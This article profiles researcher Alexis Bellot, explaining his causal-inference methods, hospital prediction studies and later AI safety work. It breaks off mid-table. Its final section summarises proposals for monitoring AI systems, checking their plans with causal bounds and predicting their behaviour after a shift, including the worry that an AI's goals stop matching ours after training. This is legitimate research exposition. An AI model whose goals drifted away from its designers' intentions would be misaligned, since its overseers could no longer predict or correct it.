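# Alexis Bellot: from causal machine learning to AI safety research at Google DeepMind

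## Education and doctoral research at Cambridge, 2017 to 2021

Alexis Bellot is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He works on causal inference, the study of what we can learn from data and assumptions about the effects of an action, rather than about which things tend to occur together. After a doctorate at Cambridge and a postdoctoral year at Columbia University, he joined DeepMind in May 2022, where his work has moved towards the safety of AI systems.

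His papers use a small vocabulary over and over, and one invented example covers most of it.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. The doctors mostly give a new drug to the people who look worst. (None of these numbers is real.)

| | Treated | Of these, recover | Untreated | Of these, recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
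| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug improves outcomes by ten points among both severe and mild patients. It looks harmful in the overall figures because they compare a treated group of mostly severe patients with an untreated group of mostly mild ones.

A *structural causal model* is a way of writing down how such numbers come about. It is a set of functions, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from other variables and from unobserved factors. Here severity S comes from unobserved factors alone, treatment T from severity plus whatever else sways the doctor, and recovery R from severity, treatment and luck. An *intervention* means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside; the notation for "give everyone the drug" is do(T = 1). In the model, one strikes out the function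 for T, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves the other functions alone. Severity keeps its even split, so

$$P(R=1 \mid do(T=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.70,$$

while giving the drug to no one yields 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60. The drug helps, by ten points. (This takes for granted that, among patients of equal severity, nothing else that affects recovery influenced who got the drug.)

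A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Suppose a severe patient got the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. We can't tell from the table, which shows that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. If everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, then 80% of the treated patients who recovered would have done so anyway. If no one would recover both with and without the drug, that share is 0%. The data therefore give only *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data and the assumptions allow, which here are 0% and 80%.

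If the hospital had never recorded severity, only the bottom line of the table would remain, and adding more patients would not correct it. This problem is called *unobserved confounding*. An unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome, so the association between them does not accurately measure the action's effect.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the setting where people gather data and the setting where they use a conclusion or system based on it. For example, a second hospital might have the same mix of patients, but its doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. If 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover there, a program that learned at the first hospital to predict recovery from treatment alone would wrongly predict that untreated patients are more likely to recover, although neither the drug nor the disease has changed.

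### Imperial, Oxford and the Cambridge thesis

In a CV on his website, Bellot (2023) lists a first-class honours degree in mathematics from Imperial College London (2013 to 2016) and a master's in applied statistics, with distinction, from Oxford the following year. He did his doctorate in applied mathematics at Cambridge from September 2017 to May 2021, with a scholarship from the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to a later CV.

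His supervisor was Mihaela van der Schaar, whose group develops machine learning for healthcare. She co-authored most of the papers below. According to the van der Schaar Lab, Bellot won a G-Research prize for doctoral students in 2019, and Cambridge awarded his doctorate in June 2021.

Bellot's first papers were about survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The index ML Anthology lists three from 2018, two of them on "competing risks", where a patient may die of something else before the disease under study runs its course. Bellot's thesis, *Hypothesis testing and causal inference with heterogeneous medical data*, was on a different subject. It starts from the observation that medical data increasingly come from passively accumulated hospital records, or from genetic studies with a great many variables and few samples, and that standard methods often fit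 such data badly.

The thesis has two parts. One develops statistical tests for awkward kinds of data: sets of measurements such as a patient's readings over a hospital stay, studies that some people were more likely to enter than others, and high-dimensional data such as gene expression. The other is about unobserved confounding. Bellot showed that it can make machine learning systems perform substantially worse on new data when they are trained in the usual way, by minimising average error on the training set. He proposed a different training principle and proved that it generalises to a wider set of distributions. He also gave algorithms that provably recover causal structure despite hidden confounders, if the confounders meet certain assumptions.

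The first of the three methods described next is part of the thesis. The other two date from the same years, but Bellot's summary of the thesis does not list them.

### Testing for dependence with generated data

In the invented example, one can easily check whether the drug matters by splitting the patients by severity and comparing recovery within each group. Statisticians call this a question of conditional independence, which asks whether X (the drug) and Y (recovery) are independent after accounting for Z (severity). Splitting stops working when Z contains many variables. A geneticist may want to know whether one mutation affects a tumour's response to a drug after accounting for several hundred other mutations, but is unlikely to find two tumours that match on all the others.

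Bellot and van der Schaar (2019), in *Conditional Independence Testing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite a proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that no conditional independence test can control false positives for every possible distribution and still have useful power (the probability of detecting a real dependence), so some assumption is unavoidable. An earlier method, the conditional randomization test of Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, assumes that the analyst already knows the distribution of X given Z. Bellot and van der Schaar proposed learning that distribution from the data.

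They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data.

1. Train the generator to produce values of X from Z and random noise, until the discriminator can no longer pick them out.
2. For the values of Z in the data, generate many artificial versions of X. Each has roughly the right relation to Z. The generator never sees Y, though, so any link to Y can run only through Z.
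3. Measure how strongly X and Y depend on each other in the real data, and do the same for each artificial version of X. Bellot and van der Schaar used distance correlation, which picks up curved relations as well as straight-line ones.
4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial data sets in which the dependence is at least as strong as in the real one.

If X and Y are independent given Z, the real data set is one more draw from the same source as the artificial ones, and it will rank in the top 5% about 5% of the time. If it ranks above nearly all of them, that is evidence that something beyond Z links X and Y.

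This reasoning is exact only for a perfect generator. For an imperfect one, Bellot and van der Schaar proved that the false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator. The test's validity therefore depends on how well the generator has learned the distribution of X given Z, which an analyst with a few hundred samples cannot check with certainty.

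The generator could also ruin the test by coming close to reproducing the real X. The artificial data would then fool the discriminator but have the same link to Y as the real data. A third network therefore estimates how much information the artificial X holds about the real X, and training penalises the generator for that information. In simulations, a heavier penalty increased the test's power but also produced more false positives.

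The main simulations used 500 samples and kept the strength of the link between X and Y roughly constant as Z grew. On Gaussian data with linear relations, all the tests did about equally well. On heavier-tailed data, and on data with randomly chosen non-linear relations, the new test kept its power while the older kernel-based tests and Candès's conditional randomization test lost power. The comparison with Candès's test is somewhat unfair, because Bellot and van der Schaar ran it with a Gaussian assumption that the data were designed to violate.

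Bellot and van der Schaar also tried the test on real data from 474 cancer cell lines, looking for links between 466 mutations and the response to PLX4720, a drug that inhibits the BRAF protein. As expected, the test flagged two BRAF mutations (p below 0.001). It found no link for the gene FLT3 (p = 0.521), whereas the conditional randomization test did (p = 0.017), and they cite a genetic study in support of their result. They also highlight two genes, PIP5K1A and MAP3K5, as dependencies that the older methods missed. This is true of the elastic net, a penalised linear regression that ranked them 19th and 78th, but less clear for the conditional randomization test, whose p-values of 0.024 and 0.012 are also below the usual 5% threshold. Because nobody knows the true causal links in these data, the example illustrates the method but does little to validate it.

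Shi, Xu and colleagues (2020) built on the idea in *Double Generative Adversarial Networks for Conditional Independence Testing*. They used two generators instead of one and proved that, as the sample grows, their test controls false positives and its power approaches one.

### Synthetic controls in continuous time

What would cigarette sales in California have been without the state's anti-smoking law of 1988? This is a counterfactual about a single case, and there is no second California to look at. The synthetic control method of Alberto Abadie and colleagues builds one out of other states. The analyst picks weights so that a weighted average of the other states' sales tracks California's before the law, keeps the weights fixed, and reads the effect off the gap that opens afterwards:

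$$\hat{\tau}(t) = Y_{1,t} - \sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i Y_{i,t}.$$

Here $Y_{1,t}$ is California's sales at time t, and the sum is the synthetic California.

The method needs figures for the same dates everywhere, and it assumes that one fixed average will do for all time. Bellot and van der Schaar (2021), in *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time*, dropped both requirements. They first draw a smooth curve through each comparison unit's observations, whatever the dates. Then they let *changes* in the treated unit follow from changes in the others, through a differential equation:

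$$z_t = z_{t_0} + \int_{t_0}^{t} f(z_s)\, W\, d\mathbf{Y}_s.$$

The hidden state z stands for something like a country's economy, and the published figures are only measurements of it. **Y** collects the comparison curves, and f is a neural network, so the relation can be nonlinear and can vary as the state changes. W holds one weight per comparison unit. A penalty pushes many of these weights to zero, so a reader can see which few states or countries the answer depends on. The analyst trains the network on the period before the policy, then runs the equation forward from the policy date with the comparison units' real curves to estimate the path the treated unit would have followed without the policy.

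The most important test used simulated data, where the true counterfactual is known. Bellot and van der Schaar used the Lorenz system, a standard set of equations with chaotic behaviour. They trained the new method on 200 time points with 20 comparison series and measured its error over the next 200. With complete data, the error was 0.048, against 0.052 for the original method. When they deleted 70% of the observations at random, the new method's error barely rose, to 0.049, while the original's rose to 0.055. The new method's lead is modest, about one to two times the variation between runs (0.003).

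The improvements on real policies look much larger but deserve less weight. For Spain's current account before the euro, the error fell from 0.0339 with the original method to 0.0003 with the new one. For California it fell from 0.0248 to 0.0001. These figures measure only how closely each model fits the years before the policy, about 19 yearly observations in each case, and a neural network can fit 19 points closely without learning anything that holds in later years. The choice of method hardly mattered for California, where most methods relied on the same five states and all of them found that the law had a substantial effect. For Spain, the original method estimated that the current account would have been near zero outside the euro, while the new one drew on a different set of countries and estimated a surplus, and the data are not enough to determine which is right.

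Bellot and van der Schaar showed that the estimate is unbiased when the underlying system is linear, and said they expected some bias when it is not. The published method also gives no margin of error for its estimates.

A year later, Bellot co-authored *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Seedat, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same kind of equation to individual patients under treatment. This involves a harder form of confounding, because a patient's changing condition affects both the next treatment and the final outcome. *Stabilized Neural Prediction of Potential Outcomes in Continuous Time* (2024) presents its method as the first in continuous time to adjust properly for this confounding, which implies that the 2022 method did not.

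### Finding out which variable drives which

To use synthetic controls, a scientist must know which series is the target and which ones inform it. Often the scientist does not know this. For example, they may have scattered measurements of ten proteins in a cell but not know which proteins act directly on which others.

The usual approach treats time as a sequence of steps and asks whether one variable's past helps to predict another's next value. The trouble is that the answer depends on the length of the step. If A drives B and B drives C, someone who measures rarely will find A's movement already in C at the next reading, and will draw an arrow from A to C that should not be there. Bellot, Branson and van der Schaar (2021), in *Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time*, defined the arrows without reference to any step. (Kim Branson was at GlaxoSmithKline. The paper appeared at the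 ICLR conference in 2022, after Bellot had moved to Columbia, though he did most of the work at Cambridge; his CVs list it under another title.) Each variable obeys an equation of the form

$$dx_j(t) = f_j(\mathbf{x}(t))\,dt + dw_j(t),$$

where w is random noise, and an arrow runs from k to j exactly when $x_k$ appears in $f_j$, that is, when it directly affects the rate at which $x_j$ changes.

The method finds the arrows by giving each $f_j$ its own neural network, solving the equations numerically from a starting point, and adjusting the networks until the solution passes close to the observations, which can be irregularly spaced in time. Without a penalty, each network would use every input a little, and every arrow would appear. The penalty treats the connections from each input as a group and can set the whole group to exactly zero. A first round of fitting gives a rough estimate of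 each group's strength. A second round penalises each group in inverse proportion to a power of that estimate, which removes weak links and leaves strong ones almost unchanged.

Bellot and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the true graph with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. Measuring more often over the same period adds little because neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so the system must also be observed for longer. The proof also assumes that every variable driving the system is measured. Bellot and colleagues remark that the method worked despite an unmodelled constant in one of their simulations, but this is weak evidence that it can handle a hidden common cause, which can make two variables move together when a constant cannot.

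All the experiments used simulated systems whose true graphs were known. On the Rössler system, another chaotic benchmark, with 10 variables, the method found 96% of the true arrows, and 2% of the arrows it drew were false. With 50 variables, the figures were 95% and 4%. The best rival, which also worked in continuous time, found 97% in the larger system, but 31% of its arrows were false. A model of how yeast breaks down glucose was much harder. The method found 84% of the arrows, more than any competitor, but 44% of the arrows it drew were false. Bellot and colleagues attributed this to the very different scales of the chemicals involved and called it an open challenge. Every method's results are somewhat inflated, because Bellot and colleagues set the cut-off for counting an arrow at the value that gave the best score, which can't be computed without the true graph.

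A 44% false discovery rate would be a serious problem for a biologist. Such a model is meant to let researchers simulate interventions before trying them in a laboratory, by altering a link in the trained network and running the system.

### Two studies of hospital records

Alongside the work on methods, Bellot worked with clinicians and health researchers on ordinary prediction. Two of the clinical papers that Bellot lists from 2020 reached opposite conclusions on much the same question, whether machine learning outperforms logistic regression. Logistic regression, the standard model in medicine, turns a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability.

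*Predicting the Risk of Inpatient Hypoglycemia With Machine Learning Using Electronic Health Records*, published in *Diabetes Care* with Y. Ruan as first author, is about predicting dangerously low blood sugar in hospital patients with diabetes. The data covered 17,658 patients and 32,758 admissions to one large university hospital between 2014 and 2018. Of the 18 models the team compared, the best was XGBoost, which fits many small decision trees one after another, each improving on the predictions so far. It scored 0.96, against 0.75 for logistic regression. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has an episode than to one who does not, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

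The gap is very large, though both figures come from cross-validation within a single hospital's records. The review *Data-based modeling for hypoglycemia prediction* describes a different inpatient model that scored 0.90 on internal validation and 0.86 to 0.88 on external validation. Ruan, Bellot and their co-authors called for real-time trials. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles have since evaluated a newer model prospectively, using data from 143,124 admissions, according to HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026). A doctor can use a model of this kind to rank patients by risk, but not to learn what changing someone's insulin dose would do, for the same reason that the bottom line of the invented table is misleading about the drug.

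The other study was larger and found almost no difference. *Logistic regression and machine learning predicted patient mortality* (Cowling, Cromwell and colleagues, 2020) used age, sex, local deprivation and 202 to 257 diagnosis codes to predict death within a year. The data came from national records for England from 2015 to 2017. Bellot was the third author. The scores mean the same as above.

| Patients admitted for | Number | Died within a year | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
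|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 200,119 | 17.2% | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| Hip fracture | 169,646 | 27.2% | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 56,515 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.803 |

Neural networks, which the team tried afterwards, did worst in all three groups. Boosted trees can capture interactions, where two conditions together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Cowling and colleagues suggest that this didn't help much because most diagnosis codes are rare, and two rare codes seldom occur in the same patient. The trees' one advantage was that their predicted probabilities matched outcomes for patients at very high risk, while logistic regression overstated the danger. The hypoglycaemia models also used vital signs, laboratory results and procedures, which may partly explain why flexible methods gained so much more there.

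A later analysis of 422,534 admissions, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, also found that logistic regression and XGBoost predicted death in hospital about equally well, scoring 0.976 and 0.973. The paper was about a flaw in such predictions. Codes from the same admission can reflect events that happened after a doctor would want the forecast, so they partly reveal the outcome. Cowling and colleagues also used codes from the admission itself, which may explain some of their models' accuracy. This affects the comparison between the two methods less, since both used the same codes.

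## Causal theory at Columbia and Google DeepMind, 2021 to 2024

Unobserved confounding and distribution shift are both problems in the medical data Bellot worked with at Cambridge. From 2021 to 2024 he studied both problems in general, focusing mostly on what one can conclude when the data are insufficient for an exact answer.

Bellot was a postdoctoral scientist at Columbia University from June 2021 to May 2022. His adviser was Elias Bareinboim, who directs Columbia's Causal Artificial Intelligence Lab and wrote his doctorate, on generalising causal conclusions, under Judea Pearl at UCLA. Bellot was also a teaching assistant for two courses in causal inference. He moved to DeepMind in May 2022, and from May 2023 to May 2024 he was also a visiting researcher at Imperial College London, where he taught a ten-hour course on the foundations of causal inference.

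### Bounds

Take the invented hospital again, and suppose that nobody recorded how severe each case was. Half the patients got the drug and 58% of those recovered, which makes 29% of all patients. If the hospital had treated everyone, these people would still have recovered. We know nothing about how the untreated half would have done on the drug. Perhaps none of them would have recovered, perhaps all. So

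$$0.29 \;\le\; P(R=1 \mid do(T=1)) \;\le\; 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79.$$

The same reasoning gives a range of 36% to 86% for treating no one. The true values, 70% and 60%, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these data which choice is better.

Each interval is as wide as the share of patients who got the other option, however large the hospital. It is also easy to check that two intervals of this kind overlap whatever the figures are, so anyone who wants a definite answer has to add an assumption or run an experiment. Much of Bellot's work in these years is about which assumptions narrow the range, and by how much. (He later used bounds to predict the behaviour of AI agents.)

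### Transportability

Transportability is the question of when a conclusion from one setting holds, exactly or within bounds, in another. Suppose the first hospital did record severity, and a second hospital differs only in its mix of patients. Then we can reuse what we know about each group and change the weights:

$$P^*(R=1 \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_s P(R=1 \mid T=t, S=s)\, P^*(S=s),$$

where the star marks the second hospital. If 80% of its patients are severe, 58% would recover with the drug and 48% without. If we don't know the mix, we can say only that between 50% and 90% would recover with the drug. The drug's benefit is ten points either way, so one conclusion transports exactly and the other only within bounds.

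That calculation depends on the assumption that the hospitals differ in no relevant way except their mix of patients. Researchers record such assumptions in a *selection diagram*. Like an ordinary causal diagram, it has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and a dashed double-headed arrow between two variables that share an unobserved cause. Researchers then add a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the settings, either in its function or in the distribution of the unobserved factors behind it. Omitting a marker is a stronger assumption than including one, because it means that the mechanism is the same in both settings.

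### The worst case for a classifier in a new setting

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program trained elsewhere would like to know how often the program could be wrong on the hospital's own patients. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim showed how to compute the highest error rate compatible with a selection diagram and the data from the old settings. They made no assumptions about the form of the functions, though their main theorems are for variables with a finite number of values.

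The method builds on an older idea of Alexander Balke and Pearl. There are only four kinds of patient in terms of how a drug affects recovery: those who recover with or without it, those who recover in neither case, those who recover only with it, and those who recover only without it. However complicated the biology is, a model needs only the share of each kind among the treated and the untreated. In larger diagrams, every variable gets a similar list of possible response rules.

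1. Give each setting, old and new, its own model of this kind.
2. Require the models of the old settings to reproduce the data observed there.
3. Wherever the diagram has no marker, require the shares of the response rules to be equal across the settings.
4. Among all the combinations that remain, find the one in which the classifier's error in the new setting is largest.

Jalaldoust and colleagues proved that the ceiling cannot be lowered without further data or assumptions. Because the list of rules grows very fast, they also gave a version that uses neural networks, in which two settings share a network wherever they share a mechanism.

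One of their simulated examples illustrates what makes a predictor reliable. The label depends on ten yes-or-no causes, and an unobserved factor flips it one time in five. A variable W records that flip almost perfectly in both old settings, but its mechanism may change. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the label and has a stable mechanism.

| The classifier uses | Error in old setting 1 | Error in old setting 2 | Error in one new setting |
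|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Here, the classifier based on an effect does far better than predicting from causes, which is safe but mediocre. Predicting from causes is a common recommendation because causal relations tend to be stable, but the best choice of predictors depends on which mechanisms stay the same.

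The neural version estimated the first classifier's worst possible error at 90%. The true figure must be close to 100%, because the diagram allows a new setting where W is the opposite of the flip. The worst case for Z should be 10%, but the reported figure is 5%. The theorem concerns the exact maximum, while the program approaches it in small steps and can stop too early. A safety guarantee should not underestimate the worst case, although here the error doesn't change the ranking of the classifiers.

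Jalaldoust and colleagues then turned the calculation into a training method. One program looks for the plausible setting in which the current classifier does worst, another retrains the classifier on all the settings found so far, and they alternate until the search finds nothing appreciably worse. They tried it on coloured MNIST, a standard test in which a classifier must judge whether a handwritten digit, shown in red or green, is five or more. Colour agreed with the right answer 90% of the time in one old setting and 80% in the other, but could have any relationship to the answer in a new one.

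Ordinary training produced a classifier with a worst-case error of about 95%. Two methods designed for robustness, group distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation, had errors of 90% and 65%, so in the worst case all three did worse than a coin toss. The new method reached about 25%, the theoretical optimum, because training removed its reliance on colour. An early classifier relied on colour, so the search found a setting where the colours were reversed, and a classifier trained on both kinds of data had to use the digit. The comparison is not direct, as the paper notes, because only the new method was given the diagram.

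The user therefore has to supply every relevant arrow, every hidden common cause and every mechanism that might change. The experiments all use correct diagrams, but if the diagram is wrong, the upper limit can be wrong too. For example, 25% would no longer be an upper limit if the people who labelled the digits had also changed their habits in the new setting. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a graph restricts the method to a fairly narrow class of problems, and that text and images are hard to describe with one.

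The project began at Columbia, or at least with Bareinboim, Bellot's adviser there. Bareinboim (2023) lists in his CV a technical report of the same title by the two of them, numbered R-88 and dated May 2023, a year after Bellot had left. But Bellot's bandit paper, described next, cites it as a 2022 report. Kasra Jalaldoust, a doctoral student of Bareinboim's, joined later and shares first authorship with Bellot. The NeurIPS paper lists Bellot's affiliation as the Columbia lab, with a footnote that he is now at Google DeepMind.

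### Using old data to speed up experiments

Someone who can run experiments can also use a bound as a starting point. In a *bandit* problem (the name comes from slot machines), an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees a reward each time. While it learns which action is best, it tries to minimize its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. In *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments* (NeurIPS 2023), Bellot, Malek and Chiappa asked how such an agent should use records from another setting.

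Their opening example is a trial of a blood pressure treatment, with a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease as the outcome. Older people make up 60% of the historical records but 40% of the trial. With the functions they chose, a low dose produces the desired result in 60% of the historical population and a high dose in 50%. In the trial population, the rate for the low dose falls to 40%, while the rate for the high dose stays at 50%. An agent that copied the best action from the historical data would start with the wrong dose, even if its estimates were perfect.

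The proposed agent starts from a selection diagram and the old records. It forms a probability distribution over all the causal models that fit them, using old data only for mechanisms without a marker. In each round it draws one model at random from this distribution, takes the action that is best in that model, and updates the distribution with the outcome. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, with a better-informed starting point. Bellot and colleagues proved that over T rounds the expected regret satisfies

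$$E[R_T \mid \text{old data}] \;\le\; \Gamma \sqrt{H \cdot T}.$$

H, the entropy of the best action given the old data, measures how uncertain the agent still is about which action is best. If the old data show which action is best, H is zero and the agent needs no experiments. If the old data are irrelevant, H takes its largest value and the formula reduces to the usual guarantee. Γ limits the regret the agent may incur per unit of information it gains.

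The theorem lowers an upper bound on regret, averaged over the models the agent considers possible. This does not by itself imply lower regret in a particular case, so Bellot and colleagues go a little far when they describe the result as guaranteeing an improvement over methods that ignore old data.

In simulations with five dose levels and the diagram from the Alzheimer's example, the new agent chose the best dose in 67% of rounds, compared with 35% for ordinary Thompson sampling, 28% for another standard algorithm and 17% for random choice. Random choice should be right 20% of the time, so the difference gives some idea of the noise in averages over ten runs. In a simpler problem with two actions, the agent identified the better action after 80 rounds when it had 1,000 old records, and after about 300 rounds without them.

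The number of differences between two settings is a poor guide to how useful the old data will be. If the settings are identical but an unobserved factor affects both action and reward, the intervals can stay wide even with unlimited data, as in the hospital example. Two settings can also differ in many mechanisms that don't affect the reward, and the old data may then determine the answer almost exactly.

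This paper is the clearest of the group on mistaken assumptions. The user must again provide the whole diagram, but an unnecessary arrow or marker only enlarges the set of models under consideration. The starting distribution becomes vaguer, but the theorems still hold, so it is safer to draw a hidden common cause when unsure whether one exists. If a necessary arrow or marker is missing, the agent may exclude the true model before it starts learning. Bellot and colleagues expect such an agent to do worse than one that never used the old data, by an amount that depends on the problem.

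Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim had studied the same question in 2017 for a few diagrams. The 2023 paper covers any diagram, but the agent can set only one variable at a time. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) extends the approach to include source experiments on several variables at once and variables that the agent cannot control in the new setting.

The co-authors, Alan Malek and Silvia Chiappa, are both at DeepMind, where Chiappa leads the Causal Intelligence team. She became one of Bellot's most regular collaborators, and ML Anthology lists five papers they co-authored from 2023 to 2025.

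### Policies under unobserved confounding

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what is observed, such as a guideline for treating a disease or a government directive. In *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding*, Bellot and Chiappa (2024) studied cases where the available data and a causal graph do not determine how well a candidate policy would work. They developed graphical characterisations of the problem and estimation methods.

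The invented hospital can illustrate bounds on a policy. Suppose its records now include severity, but some other, unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and recovery. One possible policy is to give the drug to severe patients only. Among 100 severe patients, 80 got the drug and 40 of these recovered, so between 40% and 60% would recover under the policy. Among the mild patients, who would go without, the range is 64% to 84%. Overall, 52% to 72% of patients would recover. For the reverse policy, which gives the drug to mild patients only, the same calculation yields 13% to 93%. The first range is much narrower because the doctors already treated four in five patients as they would have under that policy. In general, data are more informative about policies closer to existing practice.

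The user must know the causal graph in advance, including where hidden common causes may lie. A user who wrongly assumed that only severity mattered would report a recovery rate of exactly 65% for the first policy, when the data are compatible with any rate from 52% to 72%, and could not detect the mistake from the records.

Bellot also worked on policy evaluation with Yonghan Jung, another of Bareinboim's doctoral students. *Efficient Policy Evaluation Across Multiple Different Experimental Datasets* (Jung and Bellot, 2024) addresses the policy version of the transportability problem, in which experiments come from several sites whose populations differ from the one where the policy will be used. The paper was a second link to the Columbia group after Bellot had moved to London.

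### Where the diagram comes from

All of this requires a causal diagram, and in many fields nobody can draw one with confidence. *Scores for Learning Discrete Causal Graphs with Unobserved Confounders*, which Bellot wrote with Zhang and Bareinboim, is about learning the graph from data when some common causes are hidden. Bareinboim dates the original technical report to May 2022, the month Bellot left Columbia, and the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects Under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2024), his only paper of the period without co-authors, starts from a partial ancestral graph, which can be learned from data and represents a class of diagrams that can't be distinguished using observational data. It derives bounds on causal effects from the features those diagrams share. The user doesn't have to pick one diagram, but bounds that hold for the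 whole class can't be narrower than the best bounds for the true diagram alone.

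## The turn to AI safety and the limits of predicting agents, 2023 to 2025

Until 2024, Bellot's papers were mostly about what a doctor or an experimenter can conclude from incomplete data. In 2025 he studied what we can conclude about how an AI system will act in one setting after watching it act in another. The new work reuses much of the mathematics of bounds and transportability, but the unknown is now the AI's model of the world.

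### A gradual move

Bellot was in contact with AI safety researchers by 2023. That year the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study AI agents and their incentives, published a series of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had founded the group in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The introduction to the series thanks Bellot, as does the second post, *Causality*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues. The group did not list him among its members in its slides for a July 2023 tutorial, so he was probably an outside reader.

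In his September 2023 CV, Bellot described his work at DeepMind as "research on causality and its applications", though his interests already included "broadly the safety of AI algorithms". In a later CV, which lists papers from the end of 2024, he described the same job as research on "Causality, Safety, and Alignment of AI systems". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) His job description changed before his publications did, since none of the 31 papers on the later CV has AI safety in its title.

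His main collaborators on the new subject were Everitt and Jonathan Richens, both at DeepMind. The two had worked together on causal models of agents since at least 2022, when they co-authored *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a formal definition of an agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) then argued that an agent must learn a causal model of its environment to keep performing well under distribution shift. Bellot's 2025 paper with them assumes that the agent has such a model.

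### The case for causality

Bellot gave his reasons in *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 April 2025. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would do good. Bellot thinks the AI safety community understates the case for causality and that few convincing versions of it are available. He lists twelve arguments, some his own and some from other researchers.

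Four of the arguments are about what goes on inside an AI system: its world model, its beliefs, the explanations we give for its behaviour, and the tools researchers use to interpret its internal workings. Another four are about going from known circumstances to unknown ones: what an AI could learn from limited data, how robust it is, what it will do when circumstances change, and whether a goal that matched ours in training will still match afterwards. Two are about how to define human agency and notions such as harm and fairness. The remaining two propose checks on an AI's plans and on the design of safety tests.

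The argument treats each of an AI's beliefs as a query about what its world model predicts. If an AI believes that a fitness routine improves health, its model predicts better health when someone is assigned to the gym, regardless of that person's own preference. A belief that age should not matter for success at work corresponds to the counterfactual that the AI's assessment of an applicant would have been the same had the applicant's age been different. An observer with access to the world model could compute these predictions, but one without it has to infer them, which is a problem for causal inference.

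A second argument is that we may be able to predict an AI's actions after a shift. If the AI roughly maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, by its own standard), its choice depends on which action does best in its model of the new setting. Bounds on that comparison might let operators rule out some actions or recognise when the AI needs closer monitoring.

Bellot also suggests getting a second opinion on an AI's plans. Finding the best plan can be very hard, but estimating the effects of a given plan is a standard problem in causal inference, so people could use real data to check a plan they couldn't have come up with themselves. However, his own results on policies imply that the bounds on the estimated effects would be wide for a plan unlike anything people have tried.

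Bellot adds that it is unclear whether causal and counterfactual notions will fit every property that matters for safety. In a friendly reply to the essay, one reader complained that people often discuss how language models generalise without saying how the old and new settings are related.

Earlier, a commenter on the Working Group's second post raised a sharper objection, pointing out that someone has to decide how to divide the world into variables before there can be a causal model, and that an AI may divide it differently from us. In the exchange under Hammond and colleagues' post, the group conceded that causality does not solve this problem in general and said they mostly use it as a language for describing AI systems precisely. The objection also applies to Bellot's 2025 paper, which assumes that the AI's world model has the same variables as the observer's.

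### What an observer can know

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2025, is the main result of this period. It begins with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we predict other creatures by treating them *as if* they had beliefs. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps us guess what it will do as the climate warms. The paper treats an AI the same way, as if it consulted a structural causal model, its world model, and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. It does not claim that the AI really contains such a model. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the model.

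The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and how well they turned out, but not the AI's world model. To link these observations to the model, Bellot and his co-authors assume that the AI is *grounded* in the environment where it was observed, meaning that for every decision open to it, its model gives the correct probabilities for all the variables in that environment. This is plausible for a system that learned there by trial and error. But the assumption covers only the effects of the AI's own decisions, so the AI may still be wrong about what would happen if something else changed.

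Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, decision 0 and decision 1. Y = 1 is a good outcome, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table gives the outcomes in the original environment and what the AI expects, under each of two possible world models, once everyone has Z = 1.

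| Patient type | Z | Y, decision 0 | Y, decision 1 | Model A: decision 0 | Model A: decision 1 | Model B: decision 0 | Model B: decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
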